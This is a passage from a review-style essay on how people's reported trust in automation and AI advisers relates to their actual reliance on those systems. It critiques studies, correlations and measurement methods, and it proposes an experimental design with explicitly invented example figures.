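Kopka, Majeed and colleagues compared several questionnaires by how well each predicts whether people follow advice (*The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, December 2025). They gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. One was the researchers' own scale, which has five items on trust and five on distrust, all about the advice the person had just read. The researchers measured reliance as switching to the option the model recommended.

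The correlations with reliance changed slightly in the version that Kopka and colleagues (2026) published in July:

| Questionnaire | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New scale, trust items | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Jian scale | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| New scale, distrust items | −0.19 | −0.19 |

These figures come from only 146 people, because the others had chosen the recommended option before they saw the advice. That is too few to be sure of the ranking. The two trust scales correlated at 0.67 in the full sample. If they correlated equally strongly among the 146, a standard test of the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could explain the difference.

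Kopka and colleagues think their scale did better because it measures trust, while the Jian scale mostly measures perceived trustworthiness. A simpler explanation is that their items are more compatible with the behaviour the researchers recorded. Their items concern one piece of advice, and two of the five trust items are about following it or relying on it, whereas the Jian items are about a system in general. The very low figure for the general tendency to trust technology also fits this explanation.

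Another problem is that participants rated their trust after they had decided. Someone who has just followed advice has a reason to say she feels good about it, so reliance may have raised trust as well as resulted from it.

### When the questions change the answers

Asking about trust beforehand avoids that problem but may change the behaviour being studied. Psychologists have found that questions about a behaviour can alter it, and they call this the question-behaviour effect. A person who has just rated how wary she is of a system might look at its next recommendation more critically.

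Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether asking people about trust changes how they use an AI system. The 149 participants looked for patterns in pictures with the system's help. Some answered questions about trust before the first of two blocks and others only before the second, and within each group some got a short questionnaire and others a long one. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire affected how often people agreed with the system or how long they took. Their reliance matched the system's reliability as stated in the instructions.

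This is reassuring, but the study could have missed a modest effect. An experiment with about 75 people in each half has a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is nearly half a standard deviation or larger. The participants also knew how reliable the system was supposed to be, so a questionnaire may have had less influence on them.

Asking people for a first answer, before they see the system's recommendation, may be more likely to change their reliance than asking them about trust. Researchers need the first answer to calculate the switch rate, and some designers recommend asking for it because they hope people who have committed to an answer will resist bad advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who answered first accepted more incorrect recommendations than those who saw the prediction straight away. An earlier experiment had found the opposite, so the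 direction of the effect probably depends on the task. A switch rate describes people who had to answer first, and they may rely on the system differently from people who use it normally.

### A study plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know why people keep relying on an AI adviser after it gets worse. Participants use sensor readings to decide whether a machine needs servicing. In a pilot study, people working without the adviser are right 70 percent of the time.

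In the main study, 400 participants complete two rounds. Each round starts with 20 learning cases, in which participants see the adviser's recommendation and then the right answer, whether or not they followed the recommendation, so even those who distrust the adviser observe how well it works. The adviser's accuracy in these cases is 90 percent in one round and 60 percent in the other, and half of the participants get the less accurate version first. Before the second round, participants are told that engineers have changed the adviser, but not whether it has improved.

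The questions come after the learning cases:

- Beliefs: how many of the next 20 recommendations will be right, with a small bonus for a good estimate, and a factual question about which sensors the adviser uses. Participants also estimate their own accuracy without it.
- Trust: the three S-TIAS items, with the item on reliability scored separately because it is about a belief.
- Intention: how often they expect to follow the adviser in the next ten disagreements.

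Participants then complete 20 test cases. In each one, they answer, see the recommendation and give a final answer. They get no feedback, so their ratings stay current. The switch rate measures reliance, and the software also records how often participants open the full sensor history to check a recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same order on a smaller scale, comparing the trust people report after one decision with whether they switch on the next.

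The test cases are equally hard in both rounds, and the recommendations are right 75 percent of the time in each, so any difference in switching must come from what people learned earlier. If people's errors are unrelated to the adviser's, each person should disagree with the adviser in about eight of the 20 cases in each round, or 16 over both rounds.

The researcher uses two smaller groups of 100 to check the measurements. One answers no questions about the adviser until the end, and the other gives no first answers. If either group agreed with the adviser more or less often than the main group, that would show that the questions or the first answers had changed people's reliance. These group sizes give the researcher a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

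Say that after the good learning cases, participants on average expect 17 of 20 recommendations to be right, rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7, plan to follow the adviser in six of ten disagreements, and do so. The table gives five possible results after the poor learning cases (all the numbers are invented):

| Expected correct (of 20) | Trust (1 to 7) | Planned switches (of 10) | Actual switches (of 10) | Where the change stops |
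| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | Before beliefs |
| 13 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | Between beliefs and trust |
| 13 | 4.0 | 6 | 6 | Between trust and intention |
| 13 | 4.0 | 3 | 6 | Between intention and reliance |
| 13 | 4.0 | 3 | 3 | Nowhere |

If nothing changes, people have not noticed that the adviser is worse, and a clearer display of its errors might help. If they expect more errors but trust it as much as before, something other than its record, such as its maker's reputation, is keeping their trust up. The researcher can take that unchanged trust score seriously because S-TIAS scores differed by more than two points between McGrath and colleagues' descriptions of a good system and a bad one.

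If trust falls but plans to follow the adviser do not, participants' estimates of their own accuracy may explain why. Participants who think they would get only 10 of 20 right alone have good reason to keep following an adviser that gets 13. If people plan to follow the adviser less but then follow it as much as before, the cause is probably in the test cases, such as time pressure or recommendations that look convincing one at a time. Records of what participants checked would help to tell these causes apart, since people in a hurry would rarely open the sensor history.

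Switching could also fall while trust stays the same. People would then be adjusting their reliance without any change in trust that the questionnaire can detect, which would count against Lee and See's account.

The last row of the table fits their account but does not prove it. Lower expectations could reduce reliance directly, while trust also falls but has no effect on reliance. To test this, the researcher could give all participants the same recommendations, half in a pleasant voice and half in a flat one. If the pleasant voice raised trust and switching but left the accuracy estimates and self-confidence unchanged, it would be much harder to argue that beliefs alone explain reliance.

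## How closely trust and reliance go together

If trust guides reliance, people who trust a system more should rely on it more, other things being equal. Many experiments have recorded both, often while studying something else. The relation is usually positive, but weaker than one would expect from most discussions of trust as a way to improve reliance.

### Correlations across people

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed these experiments in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, using "dependence" to mean reliance in the broad sense. They found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people, and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. The individual correlations below come from an earlier version of the review, the first chapter of Patton's 2023 dissertation.

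Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its parent society's annual conference. To qualify, a study had to measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by what people did, either turning the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton excluded studies that reported only how accurate people were. Fourteen articles compared trust and reliance in general, four also varied workload, and six varied the automation's reliability. Patton excluded many other papers because they reported too few statistics.

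Patton lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight of them are negative. The average is 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the differences in reliance. Put another way, someone with above-average trust has about a 55 percent chance of above-average reliance, if both are normally distributed. A coin toss would give 50. (Patton calls 0.15 a weighted average and later gives 0.13. The listed figures average 0.145 if each counts equally and 0.165 if larger samples count for more, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

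The range is less informative than it looks because both ends come from small samples. The correlation of 0.71 comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments, and the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. The correlation of −0.23 comes from 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment and is compatible with anything from −0.63 to 0.27. Some of the variation is probably real, though. In a 2020 study of 360 people by Chien and colleagues, trust correlated with compliance at 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and at 0.09 when it did more.

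Chien and colleagues' study supplies five of the 25 correlations in the average and about half of the participants, counting people each time they appear. Another study gave a figure for its significant correlation but not for a nonsignificant one, which would make the average slightly too high. Patton also combined questionnaires about a particular system with questionnaires about automation in general. The review is good evidence that the typical correlation is low, but I wouldn't rely much on the average's second decimal place.

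*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports correlations several times the average in the review. Students used advice from an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. In the first experiment, with 72 students, trust correlated with following the advice at 0.45, a result already in Patton's list. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 among those who also saw how confident the aid was and 0.67 among those who did not. Pharmer and colleagues call these figures relatively low, because even 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained.

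The study's design may have strengthened the link between trust and reliance. Students saw a score after every trial, so they could tell whether following the aid had helped. The trust question also closely matched the behaviour, since it was about whether they trusted the aid to give accurate advice. They answered it after the last trial, on a short questionnaire that also covered whether they had followed the advice, so some may have inferred their trust from what they remembered doing.

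In Spillner and colleagues' study of predictions about university students, reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Researchers often expect two measures of the same thing to correlate at at least 0.5 or 0.7, so Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are different things.

The experiment is better evidence than the correlation that trust and reliance are distinct, because some conditions affected only one of them. Having to answer before seeing the system's prediction made people accept more of its mistakes but did not change their reported trust overall. Among people who saw explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 for those who answered first and 3.09 for those who didn't. Among people who saw no explanations, the figures were 3.20 and 3.25. People who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust in the system but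 did not rely on it more.

### A null result from Army pilots

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found no relation between trust and reliance. Seventeen military aviators used a simulator in which they had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems at the same time. Each completed four trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and were prompted to do so when their performance slipped. Before the trials they filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the Jian scale.

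Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators used the automation, whether they engaged it on their own initiative or accepted the prompts. The task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities for each task (17 aviators in four trials), they handed over resource management on their own initiative 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

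Ranes and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that reported trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, roughly three times the average correlation in Patton's review. Running four trials with each aviator measures that aviator more precisely but does little to make up for having so few aviators. The study does show fairly convincingly that the kind of task and the workload can matter enough to show up in a small sample when trust does not.

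### Trust and looking

Patton separately averaged the correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation, and found a mean of −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. Patton therefore suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. It can also be measured without interrupting the operator with a questionnaire.

The figure rests on little data, however. It averages three correlations from two studies, one with 35 people and one with six, and gives both studies' results equal weight per correlation. Weighting by the number of participants gives −0.27. Patton also left out a study of 45 people in which those who trusted an aid more were *more* likely to open additional information before accepting its advice. Clicking and reading take more effort than a glance, which is a reason to treat that study separately. Including it weakens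 the average to −0.14.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*, combined three experiments and found that the relation between trust and attention depended on the kind of trust. People looked less often at an automated monitoring system when they trusted its performance more. Trust based on its process or purpose showed no such relation. This makes sense, since an operator who glances at the display mainly learns how the system is performing.

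But people also look less when they are busy. Patton describes a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which a heavier workload reduced both trust and the time people spent looking at the automated task. Anyone who inferred trust from these eye movements would have concluded that trust had increased.

### When the automation itself changes

These correlations all compare one person with another. Experimenters can also change the automation's reliability and measure the effect on trust and reliance. Patton's dissertation describes a consistent pattern in which both rose and fell with reliability. In the 2024 article, higher reliability increased trust ratings about twice as much as it increased reliance. According to Pharmer and colleagues, this compares effect sizes, which measure a change against how much people normally differ.

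Trust can track capability smoothly while sensible reliance may move in jumps, so it would be a mistake to infer that people are only half as responsive as they should be. Suppose a user is right 70 percent of the time and an adviser improves from 85 to 95 percent. If the user cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, she should follow the adviser every time, both before and after the improvement. Her trust should rise, but her reliance should stay the same. If the adviser had instead improved from 65 to 75 percent, her best policy would have switched from ignoring it to following it.

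Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found the opposite pattern, in which reliance changed but trust did not. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, in proportions of 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation and could then switch their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other half. Participants rated their trust every ten pictures, and these ratings did not change reliably in either group. However, their switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid was improving and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse. The difference between these two trends was significant, although neither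 trend was significant alone.

Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. That may be right, but a switch rate can follow an aid's accuracy even if nobody has learned anything about the aid. Suppose people's first answers are right 70 percent of the time. In disagreements, they switch 50 percent of the time when their first answer was wrong, because they were less sure of it, and 30 percent of the time when it was right. An aid that is always right disagrees only with wrong answers, so they switch in 50 percent of disagreements. When the aid is right half the time, 70 percent of the disagreements involve first answers that were right, and the switch rate is:

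0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%

The rate has dropped by 14 points, roughly the total of the observed trends over six blocks, while people's trust and habits have stayed the same. Calculating switch rates separately for right and wrong first answers would show whether this happened.

Even where trust and reliance change together, reliability might be affecting each of them separately. Researchers try to address this by testing for mediation, which means estimating how much of the effect of reliability on reliance passes through trust. Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect, two by Eric Chancey and colleagues (2015 and 2017) and one by Hussein and colleagues (2020). Lee and See's account predicts this result, but it is not conclusive, because the experimenters controlled the automation's reliability and not people's trust. A belief about the automation's accuracy that rose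 along with trust could have produced the same result.

Workload should be a good way to separate trust from reliance, since an overloaded operator may have to use automation she doesn't trust. The studies Patton found were inconclusive. In one, a heavier task load increased trust and compliance with alarms, but people relied most (in Meyer's narrow sense) when the load was light. In another, task load changed neither trust nor reliance, though people looked at the automated task less when the load was heavier.

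### Noise and other causes

One explanation for the weak correlations is that researchers measure trust and reliance badly. Random error in either measure makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the reliance measure)

"Reliability" here is meant statistically, as the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of behaviour 0.6, the correction divides the correlation of 0.15 by √0.48, which gives 0.22, still a weak correlation. Noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.15 only if both measures had a reliability of about 0.3, and a questionnaire with a reliability that low would be hard to publish.

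A reliability of 0.6 for behaviour is a realistic guess. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of people's switch rates was 0.263, a variance of 0.069. Participants had only about six disagreements each, so chance alone would produce a variance of roughly 0.030. The remaining 0.039 is about 57 percent of the total. Correcting their correlation of 0.25 in the same way, again with 0.8 for the questionnaire, raises it to about 0.37. More cases per person would have reduced the variance due to chance, and they are easy to add.

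Measurement error does not explain the difference in effect sizes either. It multiplies an effect size by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the trust measure has a reliability of 0.8, the reliance measure would need a reliability as low as 0.2 for error alone to make its effect size half that for trust.

Lee and See would explain the weak correlation by pointing to the other causes of reliance. These must be part of the explanation, but they explain less than one might expect. If six independent and equally important causes completely determined reliance, each would correlate with it at 1/√6, or 0.41. A correlation of 0.22 would require about 21 such causes. So either trust is one of the less important reasons why some people rely on a system more than others do, or the usual way of calculating the correlation misses some of trust's influence.

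### Differences between people and changes within them

Nearly all the correlations above measure whether people who trust a system more than other people do also rely on it more. Lee and See's account is mainly about whether a person relies on a system more when her own trust in it increases. These two questions can have completely different answers.

Suppose four operators use the same controller for a week in which it works well and a week in which it has a fault. Eva and Gita have little confidence in their manual control, and Finn and Hugo have a lot. Gita and Hugo are also harsh raters, who give a 4 where the others would give a 7. (The numbers are invented.)

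| Operator | Trust, good week | Trust, bad week | Time on automatic, good week | Time on automatic, bad week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | 7 | 5 | 90% | 70% |
| Finn | 7 | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| Gita | 4 | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Hugo | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30% |

From the good week to the bad week, every operator's trust falls by two points and their use of the controller falls by 20 percentage points. Trust and use are therefore perfectly correlated within each person, but across the four operators the correlation is zero in both weeks. Pooling all eight observations gives a correlation of 0.25, which matches neither the relation within each person nor the relation between people.

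Self-confidence and rating habits hide the relation between trust and reliance in this example, and both are common enough in real life. Laboratory studies make the problem worse by giving everyone the same system. If all the participants use an aid that is right 87 percent of the time, differences in their trust can't reflect differences in the aid. The differences in trust come largely from temperament, which errors each person happened to notice, and how each person uses a seven-point scale.

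Lee and Moray's work suggests that this matters in practice. Patton's list includes three correlations from their 1992 experiment, all between −0.17 and −0.23. Yet in their 1994 study, which followed the same operators over time, trust minus self-confidence was closely related to the use of automatic control. The comparison isn't exact, because the later analysis also included self-confidence and previous use, but it does show that an average across people can reveal little about how one operator changes from run to run.

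However, few researchers have looked for a strong relation within each person, so it remains mostly a possibility. They would need to measure each person's trust and reliance repeatedly, then analyse whether the two depart from that person's averages together. Even a strong relation would not prove that trust was the cause, since a fault can both lower trust and make the automation less useful.

### Trust in one thing, reliance on another

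Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility predicts weak correlations when the questionnaire and the behaviour concern different things, as they do in many studies of automation. In the Army experiment, for example, the aviators rated their trust in the automation as a whole once per trial, but they decided task by task whether to use it. An aviator might have trusted the automation with tracking but not with communications, and a single score of 5 could not have predicted both decisions.

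Sato and colleagues' result fits the same pattern, since only trust in performance went with less checking of performance. The ranking of questionnaires in Kopka and colleagues' study of health advice also fits. Matching the trust measure more closely to the behaviour should therefore raise the correlation, but the match can be too close. A question about whether someone trusts the system enough to follow its next recommendation will predict behaviour well because it really measures intention.

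### When people have little choice

Trust also can't influence reliance much if people have no real alternative to using the automation. Hoff and Bashir, whose 2015 review Patton draws on, argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide, or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. In the extreme case, if an employer makes everyone use a system all the time, reliance is 100 percent whether or not people trust it, so there is no correlation to calculate.

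Even without a rule, a lack of alternatives can lead people to rely on something they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared explanations by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but used it often because it was private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

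Pal and colleagues infer that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with competence shaping trust, and convenience and embarrassment shaping reliance. Eight interviews can show that this happens but not how often, and nobody observed the habits the students described. "Reliance" may also be too strong a word, because one student said the advantage of AI was being able to check it privately, and someone who checks an answer depends on it less than someone who copies it.

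The interviews also challenge Lee and See less than they first appear to. A student who thinks an assistant is right 60 percent of the time may reasonably ask it at two in the morning, when the alternative is to stay stuck. If a teaching assistant were available at that hour and the student still chose the AI, the reason would be the embarrassment of asking, which, like effort and perceived risk, is a factor that a person weighs against trust. Lee and See's list does not include embarrassment, probably because it does not arise when people operate a pump.

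When people choose between options, researchers should measure their attitudes to each one. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people screening X-ray images advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. Participants often ignored both. Among those who did use advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it more, relative to the human, as the task went on. The study compared liking rather than trust, but researchers should compare trust in the same way, because knowing only how much a student trusts AI doesn't help much in predicting whether he will ask it or a teaching assistant.

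### Is so weak a predictor worth measuring?

Trust questionnaire scores account for perhaps 2 percent of the differences in reliance, which software can record directly. If the aim is only to predict which operators will use a system, a log of their use last week will almost certainly be a better guide than a trust rating out of 7. The weak relationship is also a strong reason to avoid the common practice of measuring reliance and calling it trust, or the reverse.

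Most people who measure trust, though, want to know about cause and effect. A designer who is thinking of changing a display wants to know what the change will do, and she can't learn that from a correlation across people. If the new display lowers reliance, she will also want to know why, and trust ratings can help her narrow down the causes, as they would for the manager of the four operators who left their controller off. The ratings can be useful for this even if they are poor at predicting which people use the system most. It is also useful to learn that trust makes no difference, as may be true in the Army data, because a campaign to raise trust would then waste money.

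Patton gives another reason, which does not depend on reliance. An operator who must use automation she distrusts is likely to find the work more stressful, and monitoring it may take attention that another task needs. A colleague who trusts the automation may use it for just as many hours and find the job much easier. Patton therefore suggests calibrating trust to improve people's experience of their work, and being much more cautious about calibrating it to correct how much they rely on a system. This seems sensible, although the example is hypothetical and Patton's review did not test it.

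The relation may also be stronger in the situations Lee and See had in mind. They claimed that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a full understanding impractical and no procedure covers the situation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on autonomous combat systems in which trust and reliance became more closely related as the systems grew more complex and the situations more novel. Judging the colour of squares or deciding whether to turn a ship left or right involves little complexity or novelty, so an average over such tasks probably understates how strongly trust influences reliance on an unfamiliar system in an emergency.

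Researchers can test that reply by giving the same people simple and complex versions of a task and comparing how closely each person's reliance follows her own trust. If the relation were just as weak in the complex version as in the simple one, the sceptic would have a much better case.
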